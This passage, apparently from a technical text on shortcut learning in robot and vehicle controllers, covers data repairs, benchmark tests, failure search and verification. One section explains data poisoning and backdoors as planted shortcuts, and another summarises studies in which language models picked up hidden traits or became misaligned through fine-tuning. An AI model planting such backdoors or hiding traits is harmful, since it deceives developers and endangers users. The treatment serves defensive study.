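Developers who can't record more data can edit what they have. Xing and colleagues used an image model called ZeroNVS to generate the right camera's view of every picture from the left camera, and the reverse. A policy trained on the result had a shortcut score of 0.15 and succeeded in 55 percent of the swapped tests. Adding a third object gave 75 percent, but if the researchers ran ten trials for each of the two swapped combinations, that is 15 successes out of 20 rather than 11, a difference that could easily be chance.

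They also tried swapping objects in a new pair of tasks, putting a banana on a plate and putting a watermelon on a plate. The training images always showed the banana task from the left with a yellow tablecloth, and the watermelon task from the right with no cloth. A program cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background and pasted the other object in its place. It then put the original object back somewhere else as a distractor. This lowered the shortcut score on the real arm from 0.8 to about 0.25. It also lowered the score in a simulator, where the policy trained on unedited images had the maximum score of 1.0.

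However, the program changes only the picture. The recorded movement still closes the gripper to fit a banana, which may be wrong for a watermelon, so the edited examples probably teach the policy where to reach better than how to grip. Xing and colleagues judged this method by the shortcut score rather than by completed tasks, because precise cutting and filling was too difficult across varied scenes. They have not tried either kind of editing on a collection as large as OXE.

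### PerturBot

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PERTURBOT*, combined three changes to the training data for π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Their robot had to put a named object into a named container, with six objects and three containers on the table. The researchers started from 500 demonstrations and aimed each change at a particular shortcut:

- An object close to the wrist camera can draw the arm away from the named target. The researchers used an image-editing model to add plausible extra objects to the wrist camera's pictures, away from the path of the grasp. They rejected any edit that would have made the recorded action wrong.
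- A familiar noun can trigger the usual action, so that the robot picks up a bowl when told to push it. The researchers added detailed captions that state the operation, the object and where the hand grips it.
- A gripper that has closed on nothing may lift anyway. The researchers added 400 short recordings of random movements and failed attempts, cut them into segments and labelled each segment with what the arm actually did.

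They tested each policy once on the same 50 arrangements. In separate sets of 50 trials, they placed a distractor near the wrist camera or made the gripper close on nothing. The table gives percentages with the half-widths of their 95 percent intervals.

| Training data | Task success | Chose the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42 ± 14 | 68 ± 13 | 82 ± 11 |
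| 1,000 demonstrations | 48 ± 14 | 66 ± 13 | 80 ± 11 |
| 500, with edited wrist views | 52 ± 14 | 36 ± 13 | 80 ± 11 |
| 500, with detailed captions | 54 ± 14 | 62 ± 14 | 78 ± 11 |
| 500, with random and failed segments | 56 ± 14 | 64 ± 13 | 44 ± 14 |
| 500, with edited views and captions | 64 ± 13 | 30 ± 13 | 76 ± 12 |
| 500, with all three changes | 84 ± 10 | 20 ± 11 | 24 ± 12 |
| 500, without the wrist camera | 26 ± 12 | 12 ± 9 | 88 ± 9 |

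Liu and colleagues explain the small gain from doubling the data with the quantity *I*(*d*; *e* | *s*), the information that the relevant evidence *e* adds about the decision *d* when the shortcut cue *s* is already known. In the successful demonstrations, a lift always follows when the gripper closes. Because the decision never varies, the camera's view of whether the gripper holds anything adds zero bits, and another 500 successful demonstrations would not change that. If the gripper opened again in one case out of ten, the decision would have 0.47 bits of entropy, and the policy would have something to learn from the camera.

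The success rates are weaker evidence than they look. Doubling the demonstrations raised success from 21 cases to 24, which is well within chance. Edited views and captions together reached 32 cases. If we treat the tests as separate samples, their advantage over doubling is 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −3 to 35. The experiment therefore does not establish that those two changes work better than doubling. Using all three changes does have a clear advantage over doubling, of 36 points, with an interval from about 19 to 53. (A case-by-case comparison might narrow these intervals, because every policy faced the same arrangements.)

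The two shortcut tests support the explanation better. Edited views nearly halved the rate at which the robot chose the distractor but hardly affected lifting after an empty grasp. The random and failed segments reduced lifting after an empty grasp but hardly affected how often the robot chose the distractor. More varied data alone would not easily explain this pattern. An edit can also do harm if it makes the recorded action wrong. In a further check, the researchers placed the extra objects anywhere in the wrist view, including on the path of the grasp, and success was only 40 percent.

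The intervals cover variation between test cases but not between training runs, which can be large. When Liu and colleagues trained the unmodified model on 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations, it succeeded in 30, 36, 42 and 48 percent of the 50 test cases. All policies had the same number of training steps, so the one with 1,000 demonstrations trained on each of them half as often as the one with 500, which may understate the value of more data. The increases are more regular than one would expect from so few test cases, so another laboratory should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

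The additional recordings took 5 to 10 seconds each, or about an hour in total. But people also had to check the edits and captions, and each training run took about four days on eight graphics processors. The recordings also show failures without showing how to recover from them, and relabelling cannot add the missing recoveries.

### Withholding a misleading input

Masking the dashboard solves the brake-light problem because the policy doesn't need any information from the light. The wrist camera, however, provides information the policy does need. Without it, the robot in the PerturBot experiment chose the distractor least often, but its overall success fell to 26 percent. In another test, it picked the named object in only 48 percent of trials, compared with 88 percent for the unmodified policy. A policy can therefore have a low failure rate on a shortcut test just because it no longer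 receives the information it needs for the task.

Developers can remove parts of each image instead of removing a whole camera. In Dai and colleagues' method, the human teacher puts small markers on the objects that matter and names them aloud. Software blacks out the rest of the picture, and the robot learns its actions from these masked images. A second network then learns to extract the same features from full images, so the robot doesn't need markers when it is in use. The researchers also digitally remove the markers from the training images, because the markers could otherwise become a new misleading cue.

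In the demonstrations for one simulated task, a red block was always on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, the robot almost always picked up the block from the middle too, while the alternative methods succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues also report higher success rates on four real kitchen-table tasks, though one had only nine test arrangements.

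The second network can reintroduce the coincidence. If a bowl always stands beside the cup in the full images, the network can infer the cup's position from the bowl's. As a fairly easy remedy, Dai and colleagues suggest collecting images of new arrangements, with the relevant objects marked but no demonstrated actions. The method also depends on the teacher identifying everything that matters. If a driver marks the road and the car ahead but forgets the pavement, the method would hide a child about to step off it.

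### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

DAgger is an older method that addresses the distribution shift a policy causes by its own actions. Developers train a policy on demonstrations, let it act, and record the situations it reaches. An expert labels each situation with the right action, and the developers add these examples to the data and retrain the policy. They usually repeat this process several times.

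This also helps against copying the last action. In the earlier 200-frame recording, the driver braked for 20 frames, and copying was wrong on only two. Suppose a policy that copies now drives the same scene in a simulator. It never brakes, so the expert corrects it on all 20 frames. Over both recordings, copying is wrong on 22 of 400 frames and scores 94.5 percent. The policy that responds to the pedestrian two frames late is wrong on eight and still scores 98 percent, so the right rule now fits the training data better than copying does.

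DAgger's main drawback is the amount of expert time it requires. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, it needed hundreds of expert answers on MountainCar, and tens of thousands on Hopper, to match a policy trained without the misleading input. The expert in those tests was a program. A human expert would have to judge the right steering angle for thousands of frames without feeling the car respond, and nobody should put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy creates.

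The corrections can also introduce new coincidences, like those that made Gao and colleagues' driving policy depend more on the route. Developers should therefore check the added examples for misleading cues as carefully as they check the original data.

### Searching for the causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues designed two algorithms for cases where nobody knows which inputs are misleading. Both start by training one network that can act on any subset of its *n* inputs. A list *G* of ones and zeros, one for each input, represents the subset. For each training example, the researchers draw *G* at random, set the inputs marked zero to zero, and give the network both the remaining inputs and *G*. The network thus learns 2ⁿ policies, one for each set of inputs the expert might have been responding to.

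The **policy execution** algorithm tests these guesses by letting the policies act:

1. Choose a subset *G*, favouring those that look good so far.
2. Run the policy for that subset through a whole episode and record its total reward.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the reward from *G*, with one weight for each input.
4. Repeat, and finally keep the inputs whose weights are positive.

Suppose a simulated car has three inputs: the pedestrian, the car's speed and the brake light. Any policy that uses the light scores 10. Without the light, a policy scores 90 with both the pedestrian and the speed, 60 with only the pedestrian, 20 with only the speed and 10 with neither. Across all eight subsets of the inputs, adding the pedestrian raises the average score by 30, adding the speed raises it by 10, and adding the light lowers it by 35. The algorithm therefore keeps the pedestrian and the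 speed and drops the light.

The linear formula makes large searches possible. Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, but the formula has only 30 weights and a constant to estimate. However, it treats each input's effect as separate from the others, which may be wrong if an input helps in some combinations and harms in others.

The **expert query** algorithm uses answers instead of rewards:

1. Let the mixture of policies act, and record the situations it reaches.
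2. Find the situations where the policies disagree most about what to do.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in those situations only.
4. Score each subset by how well its policy matches the answers, and fit the linear formula to these scores.

This needs fewer expert answers than DAgger because the expert only has to settle disagreements between existing policies. The published pseudocode fits the weights to the error and then selects the highest value, which would pick the worst subset, so an implementation needs to negate the error.

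On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution identified the true causes and, after tens of episodes, performed almost as well as a policy without the misleading input. Expert queries also identified the true causes on both tasks and outperformed DAgger with far fewer answers from the expert, but they closed only part of the performance gap.

The Atari games were harder because their inputs are images. The researchers first trained another network to summarise each image as 30 or 50 numbers, which itself reduced performance somewhat. Policy execution then improved the results in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown the resulting policy matched one trained on summaries of images without the misleading number. Expert queries did not help. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

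The search also needs each input to represent one thing. When the researchers mathematically mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Separating the causes from everything else is much harder in a camera image of a street.

De Haan and colleagues tested these algorithms only on tasks where they had added the misleading cue themselves. Policy execution deliberately runs policies that rely on the wrong inputs, so for a vehicle or a medical device it should be done in a simulator, which must reproduce the cue. When developers already know the cue, new recordings with independent variation or overlap are a better first choice, because they contain real actions and don't depend on an image generator. The algorithms' search is more useful for finding out which of many inputs to investigate.

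### Keeping track of where the data came from

All these repairs depend on provenance, the record of where each example came from and what people have done to it. Without a record of which camera took each picture, nobody can check whether the camera predicts the action. The record for each example should include the site, date, equipment, software version, operator and annotator.

Each edited example needs a link to its original, the name and version of the editing program, and the result of the check on the recorded action. Liu and colleagues also keep every edited copy in the same training, validation or evaluation set as its original, so no scene appears in both training and testing.

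Versioning means keeping each dataset exactly as it was when a policy trained on it. Developers can store a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. They should record the hash in the training log, along with the training code, settings and random seed, so that investigators can find out which examples the policy learned from after an accident. A matching hash shows only that the data have not changed since someone computed it, so developers still need to audit the labels for errors that were already there.

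Access control limits who can change the data. For example, annotators might propose labels and a second person approve them, with nobody able to overwrite an approved version. The same controls can hide the verification data from the developers.

Much of this is impossible for a model pretrained on web data. The builder of a controller can record the model's version, check its hash and test its behaviour, but usually cannot list the images it learned from, audit their captions or find out whether a test scene was among them. Even with full access, inspecting every image would be impractical, since a person looking at one per second would need nearly 32 years without a break to see a billion. The builder can control the robot or driving data added later, but this does not show what the model had already learned.

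### Deliberate tampering

In data poisoning, someone deliberately alters training data to change what the trained system does. The attacker may want to make the system perform worse in general, or to create a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular cue appears. A backdoor is essentially a planted shortcut, and it can be harder to find than an accidental one because the attacker can choose a cue that ordinary tests are unlikely to include.

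Random audits give limited protection. If an attacker has altered 100 of 100,000 examples, a random sample of 300 has only a 26 percent chance of containing any of them. The auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance, and would still have to recognise the altered example. Hashes and access control can protect the data from changes after approval, but they do not help if the data arrived already poisoned. Developers therefore also need to assess their suppliers and compare data from independent sources.

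*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from three other countries, covers risks from data suppliers, malicious changes and gradual drift in the data. It recommends tracking provenance, checking integrity with hashes, using digital signatures and controlling access. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies, covers the computer systems that run physical equipment in places such as power plants. It advises operators to consider whether AI is suitable for the task, keep human oversight and make sure the system can fail safely.

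### Traits that content filters can miss

A study mainly of language models suggests that inspecting the visible content of training data may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained and trained another copy of the original model on them. That copy also came to prefer owls. The trait generally did not pass between models built on different base models, which suggests that it is transmitted through model-specific statistical patterns and not through any meaning a reader could find.

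In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write code with security flaws without disclosing the flaws to the user. The models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The effect therefore depended on the context of the examples as well as on the code.

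Neither paper tested a robot or vehicle controller, so we can't yet assume that the same thing happens in those systems. But the conditions for the first effect could arise, because developers sometimes train one model on another's output. Xing and colleagues, for example, built their simulated dataset from successful runs of pretrained policies, and selecting runs by success also filters them by visible behaviour. As a precaution, developers can record which model generated each example and which base model it came from, and test whether a policy trained on such data differs from one trained on human demonstrations of the same tasks.

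## Testing a trained controller for unintended rules

A held-out test set can reveal a shortcut only if it contains cases where the shortcut and the intended rule lead to different actions. Test data split off from the training recordings contain the same coincidences, so they include few such cases or none. If a cue points to the wrong action in one recording out of 1,000, a controller that follows the cue scores about 99.9 percent. A larger test set of the same kind only makes that estimate more precise.

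Test data can be very close to training data, as in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and success criteria as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy can therefore pass the test by repeating the trained movement with slight corrections. To find out whether it does, a tester has to create cases that LIBERO does not contain.

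### The test procedure

1. List the cues that the controller might be using. The checks on the data supply most of them, such as the camera, the site, the background and the controller's own last action.
2. Change one cue and leave the correct action as it was.
3. Change the correct action and leave the cue as it was.
4. Let the controller act in closed loop in both cases.
5. Compare the results with a baseline. The same controller should repeat the task in the unchanged scene, and some other method should show that the changed task is possible.

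*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) calls the second step a nuisance change and the third a counterfactual change. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup that, during training, always stood on the left, on a red mat. The tester first swaps in a blue mat, then brings back the red one and moves the cup to the right.

| What the robot learned | Training scene | Blue mat, cup on the left | Red mat, cup on the right |
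|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the cup | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reach to the left | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Reach for the cup, but detect it only against red | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Reach to the left if the mat is red | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

The second robot is unaffected by the colour of the mat, but it never learned to find the cup. The third finds the cup, but only on the mat it was trained with. Each passes one of the two changed tests, so they would get the same score on a single measure of robustness. But the second needs to be trained with more cup positions, and the third with more mats.

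The changed scene must also give the controller enough information to act correctly. Chen and colleagues trained a policy on extra scenes that they had mirrored front to back. The mirrored scenes required a different reach, but the main objects appeared in much the same parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. A tester who builds such a scene will blame the controller for missing a difference that is barely visible in its camera images.

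Test software can have a similar fault. LIBERO-PRO extends LIBERO with both kinds of change. According to Chen and colleagues, its released code read the instruction from a file name that still had the original wording, so in tests with a new task, the software gave the robot the old instruction but scored it on the new task. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. After correcting it, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple script that read the target from the instruction and used the exact position of every object. The script completed 90 of 100 trials on one set of new tasks, which showed that the correct instructions were being delivered and that the tasks were possible. On the same set, π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model, succeeded in 11 percent of trials.

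### Robots that pass only the nuisance tests

The next table gives the official π0.5 model's percentage success rates in the corrected tests, with 500 trials per figure. Changing the wording or the objects' appearance usually does not change the correct action, but the tests in the last two columns require a different action.

| Group of tasks | Unchanged | New wording | New appearance | Objects change places | New task |
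|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

GR00T-N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia, showed the same pattern more strongly. When objects changed places, it succeeded in at most 2.2 percent of trials in any group.

Zhou and colleagues had already seen some of the behaviour behind such numbers. They replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup and told a policy to pick up the dressing. The policy reached for the bottle's usual spot and grasped the soup. They concluded that policies replay memorised movements and hardly use the instruction, since nonsense words such as "fdsgfdsgsd" produced nearly the same motion. As far as Chen and colleagues report, the software fault affected only the scored tests with changed instructions,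 but the claim that policies hardly use the instruction needs other evidence.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models while changing one of seven conditions at a time. On average across the models, a new camera viewpoint lowered the success rate by 62 percentage points, and a new starting pose of the arm lowered it by 60. Rewriting the instruction lowered it by 25 points, less than any other change except a new background (23).

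If rewording the instruction only slightly lowers a model's success, the model could be handling many phrasings or not using the instruction. To tell these apart, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models, did about as well as before on the Object tasks and clearly worse only on the long ones. They then changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. As Chen and colleagues note, the scene alone usually identifies the task, so a policy can do without the instruction in most of LIBERO. The Goal group is the exception, since its ten tasks share one scene.

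In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a larger simulated benchmark. It has 28 tasks for one or two arms and 19 kinds of change, with 200 trials for each combination of task and change. They compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy that they trained from scratch. Paraphrasing the instruction changed ACT's success by less than 1 percent, and they suspect that ACT ignores the instruction. In the two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 64 percent of its success when the instruction was paraphrased, 72 percent when there was no instruction, 88 percent when the instruction came from another task, and 91 percent when it consisted of random words.

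The language-robustness results favor ACT, which also had the higher success rate in unchanged scenes. In one language test, the robot receives an instruction for another task and should stop doing the original one. The benchmark apparently still scores the original task there, so a policy that ignores the new instruction scores higher. Only paraphrasing the instruction should leave the robot's behavior unchanged, and π0.5's large loss in that test is a real weakness.

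Morgan and colleagues also checked the simulator against a physical arm, using the ACT policy on five tasks under seven conditions. Simulated success explained about half of the variation in real success (R² = 0.49). Some of the mismatch must be chance, because each real figure came from only 20 trials and could easily be off by 20 points. When they expressed each result as a share of success in the unchanged scene, simulation and hardware differed by 12.3 points on average. For this one policy, the simulator was more useful for comparing the effects of changes than for predicting how often the robot would succeed.

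### Instructions that select a memorised movement

These robots do not always ignore language. Chen and colleagues recorded 381 trials in which they had changed the instruction or the scene, and a person labelled what π0.5 did in each. The robot repeated the original task in 200 trials, carried out another task from its training data in 59, mixed familiar tasks in 5, followed the change at least roughly in 101, and moved incoherently in 16. A second person independently labelled 117 of the trials, and the two labellers agreed 91 percent of the time on whether the robot had fallen back on a familiar behaviour.

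The 59 switches to another task show that the wording had an effect, because a policy that ignored language would have kept doing the original task. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction in the Goal group, the robot performed a different trained task in 21 of 30 trials.

The robot was also not replaying fixed coordinates. In nine trials, the researchers kept the instruction the same, swapped the named object with another, and then moved that other object by 10 centimetres. The arm tracked the wrong object to its new position every time. Chen and colleagues call this fault instruction-action binding. The instruction selects a familiar movement and the cameras guide its execution, but the policy does not combine the two to choose the action the scene requires.

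In another policy, the image often overrode the instruction. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model on short movements such as lowering an object, then changed the picture while keeping the instruction fixed. With the usual picture, 98 percent of movements went in the instructed direction. This fell to 66 percent with an unrelated picture of the same scene, 63 percent with no picture, and 35 percent with a picture from a movement in the opposite direction.

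Random movement would score 50 percent. The result without a picture is hard to interpret because the model had never been trained without one and might fail on any unfamiliar input. The opposing picture is better evidence because it came from the same kind of recording as the training data. With 100 cases, a score of 35 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 26 to 44 percent, which is entirely below 50, so the picture shifted the movement away from the instruction. The input that predicted the action more reliably in training probably dominates, so a tester should include cases where the two inputs conflict.

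### Retesting after a repair

If narrow data caused the binding, data in which one instruction requires different actions should weaken it. Chen and colleagues tested this on a real UR5e arm that had to put one of four objects in a box. One version of π0.5 learned from 400 demonstrations in a single layout. Another learned from 400 demonstrations spread over four mirrored layouts, so the same instruction required a different reach in each. A third used the same four layouts but trained on matching demonstrations from two layouts in the same training step.

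With objects at positions none of the versions had been trained on, the first version succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, the second in 30 and the third in 35. All three still did well in the original layout, with 40, 37 and 37 successes out of 40. The increase from 3 to 30 is far too large to be chance, but the increase from 30 to 35 could be. As in the PerturBot experiment, the kind of data mattered more than the amount. In a separate LIBERO experiment, going from 25 to 100 percent of the original demonstrations hardly helped when objects changed places, and it made results on the Object group worse.

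Repeating the earlier tests on a repaired model showed that the repair had largely corrected one unintended rule but left another in place. In the Spatial group, when the instruction gave a new destination, the official π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 trials, and the repaired model did so in 3. But when the instruction named a new object, both models still picked up the bowl. The added data had varied where destinations were, while every Spatial instruction still named the same black bowl. Passing one counterfactual test is therefore little evidence that a model will pass another, so each suspected rule needs its own test.

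### Changed behaviour behind an unchanged success rate

A robot can complete a task even when something goes wrong along the way. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) measured how robots moved in the LIBERO-Plus trials they completed: duration, the distance the arm travelled, the total opening and closing of the gripper, and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). In one successful trial, the robot dropped a bowl and picked it up again.

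When the researchers moved the camera in the Spatial tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 69.7 percent of trials and VLANeXt, another recent model, in 68.0 percent. The successful trials changed by very different amounts (the figures are medians over ten tasks).

| Change in successful trials | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | +22.5% | +4.2% |
| Average jerk of the hand | +24.1% | +3.2% |
| Gripper movement | +37.8% | +2.5% |

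Across 63 combinations of model, task group and change, the conditions that lowered the success rate most also tended to alter the remaining successful runs most, but the correlations were moderate (0.56 for gripper movement, 0.52 for duration). Longer and jerkier movements can therefore reveal a dependence on the camera position before it is clear from the success rate.

These measures can mislead because they include only successful trials. If a change makes recovery from a bad grasp impossible, the clumsy trials become failures and the remaining successes look cleaner. Higham and colleagues suggest this as one reason some changes made successful movements more uniform. A tester should record the same measures for failed trials too. The experiments also took place entirely in simulation, so it is unknown how much the effects matter on a physical arm.

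### TaxiNet: searching for failures on a runway

In the tests described so far, people choose each change. Software can also search for combinations of conditions that make a controller fail. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (Fremont et al., 2020) applies this kind of search to TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway centreline. A conventional controller uses that estimate to steer the aircraft.

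The researchers first described a range of scenes in Scenic, a language for specifying which conditions can vary and how likely each is. They varied the time of day, the weather, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. A toolkit called VerifAI drew conditions from this description, ran the whole taxiing system in the X-Plane flight simulator and scored each run.

Such a score can measure how close the aircraft came to breaking a requirement. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the centreline. A run that strays by at most 0.5 metres has a margin of 1.5 metres, and one that strays by 3 metres has a margin of −1 metre. The software can try more conditions similar to those that produced the smallest margins. If it only counted passes and failures, it would have no basis for choosing conditions until it found the first failure.

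The search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and some in which it left the runway. Fremont and colleagues then sorted the failures into distinct cases and ran tests to confirm the causes. One cause appears to have been the aircraft's own shadow, which moves with the time of day. A shadow does not change where the centreline is, so the controller in effect failed a nuisance test that the search had found automatically.

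Retraining the network based on these findings eliminated several of the failure cases and improved the system's taxiing overall, but some failures remained. After retraining, developers need to search for failures again under new conditions, for the same reason that AMLAS calls for hiding the verification data from them.

Later researchers have also used TaxiNet as a test case. Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, calculated which starting positions and headings would lead the aircraft off the runway when the network steered it. They could then inspect the camera images from those states, and in some the network had apparently treated markings at the side of the runway as the centreline. Random simulations can miss such a failure if it occurs in only a small set of states. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based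 Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities, which makes formal proofs about the system feasible.

### Looking inside the network

Other methods examine the network itself. They can suggest cues that nobody had thought of, but each has produced misleading results.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the output. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, made a related map for a network that predicts steering angles. They masked highlighted regions, checked whether the output changed, and found that only some of the regions had influenced the steering. The map was therefore not reliable without this intervention test.

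*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) found a more basic fault in some popular methods, which produced much the same map even after the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. Such a map can outline the pedestrian in a picture even if the network has learned nothing about pedestrians. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) reviewed how people use these maps to explain game-playing controllers and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. The researchers also tested some of the explanations by changing the game. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

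Tracing a behaviour to training examples can show where an unintended rule came from. The simplest way is to find the demonstration most similar to the behaviour. Chen and colleagues did this for 99 Goal trials in which a person had judged that the robot was repeating a trained task. In 87 of these trials, the nearest demonstration belonged to that task. But similarity does not prove that the demonstration caused the behaviour, and many demonstrations of one task look alike.

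Developers can use influence functions to look for the training examples that caused an unintended rule. These functions estimate, without any retraining, how a result would change if the network were retrained with slightly less weight on one example. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate how each demonstration affects a robot's success in closed loop. In hardware tests, it helped isolate demonstrations that contained spurious correlations. But *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) compared such estimates with actual retraining and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones. If the estimates point to a group of demonstrations, developers can check by retraining the network without them.

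The most direct method is to change the network's internal state and see what the robot does. Chen and colleagues first examined 45 trials in which π0.5 had carried out the wrong trained task. They compared the internal state in each trial with the states that ten trained instructions produced in the same scene. In 34 trials, the closest match was the task the robot had performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials, so the internal state contained information that the wording did not.

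They then ran 200 trials in which they kept replacing this state with one computed from another task's instruction and opening image. With π0.5, the arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 trials, compared with none of 200 control trials, but in 21 of the 50 pairs of tasks it was never redirected. With GR00T-N1.7, the arm ended nearer the other object in 121 of 200 trials. This is good evidence that the state helps to select the movement, but the robot never completed the other task. The replacement also froze the robot's view at the opening image and mixed information from the image and the instruction.

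An intervention can also change a model's output through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can happen when researchers change part of a language model's internal state. Because the output changes as expected, they draw the wrong conclusion about how the model usually works.

An internal test can fail to distinguish an unsafe controller from a better one, as happened with the UR5e arm. Using recorded scenes, Chen and colleagues swapped either the instruction or the image inside three versions of the policy. In all three, a new instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of cases, and a new image did so in about a fifth. But the versions performed very differently in trials with objects at unseen positions, where one succeeded in 1 of 50 trials and the other two, which were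 repaired models, succeeded in most of theirs.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The main limit of cue-change testing is that people test only the cues they suspect. Passing 19 kinds of change is no evidence that a controller will pass a twentieth, and only weak evidence that it will handle combinations. Colosseum V2 has 18 single changes and a nineteenth condition that applies all of them together. The single changes form 153 pairs, and testing every pair on all 28 tasks with 200 trials each would take 856,800 trials for each policy. The combined condition takes far fewer trials, but a failure there does not show which changes caused it.

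Automated search helps most with combinations of conditions, because it can concentrate its trials where the safety margin is small. It can also find a dependence that nobody suspected, such as one on shadows, as long as the simulator draws them and can vary the time of day. But it cannot find a dependence on something the simulator leaves out or never changes. If the simulated runway has no wet patches or fresh tyre marks, thousands of runs will not show how the network reacts to them.

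Independent testers can help with such omissions because they suspect different cues. A pilot, a camera engineer and a runway maintenance worker would probably each list different ones to test. The capture-recapture estimate used for document reviews also works here. If two teams each list the cues they have found to affect the controller, the overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many cues both teams have missed.

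Outsiders also check the test itself. Other users of the LIBERO-PRO code helped uncover the error that affected its published scores for new tasks. A developer who had built both the controller and the test might have accepted those scores, especially if the error had made the controller look good. Independent testers should therefore receive the test software and recordings of individual trials as well as the controller. They should also keep some of their changed scenes secret so that nobody can train on them.

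## Proving properties and estimating failure rates

Formal verification can prove that a neural network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated region, even if there are infinitely many, whereas testing shows only what a controller does in the cases someone tried. For example, engineers might prove that the network always commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, for every distance and speed within given limits. The proof holds only for the particular set of weights verified and for inputs within the region.

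### A proof on a very small network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has one input *x*, two hidden neurons and one output *y*. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

If *x* is 0.7, then *h*₁ is 0.7, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* is 0.7. If *x* is −0.7, the neurons swap roles and *y* is again 0.7. (The paper describes the output as always identical to the input, which is true only if *x* is not negative. Anyone who tested the network only on positive numbers would make the same mistake.)

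Suppose *y* must never exceed 1 for any *x* from −1 to 1. A verifier first calculates bounds. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which they cannot do. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases:

- If *x* is 0 or more, *h*₁ equals *x* and *h*₂ is 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
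- If *x* is 0 or less, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ equals −*x*, so *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

This proves the requirement. If the limit were 0.9, the same split would produce a counterexample, such as *x* = −1.

Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property, and if it rules out every such input, the property holds. To delay splitting, it lets neurons temporarily hold inconsistent values and repairs them one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. On real networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others.

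### ACAS Xu: a network trained on complete data

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Engineers had calculated the advisories in advance and stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, to reproduce the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

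These training data had few of the faults described in earlier sections. The table had a calculated answer for every combination of conditions on its grid, so the data were complete there by design and did not depend on what a human expert had noticed or recorded.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
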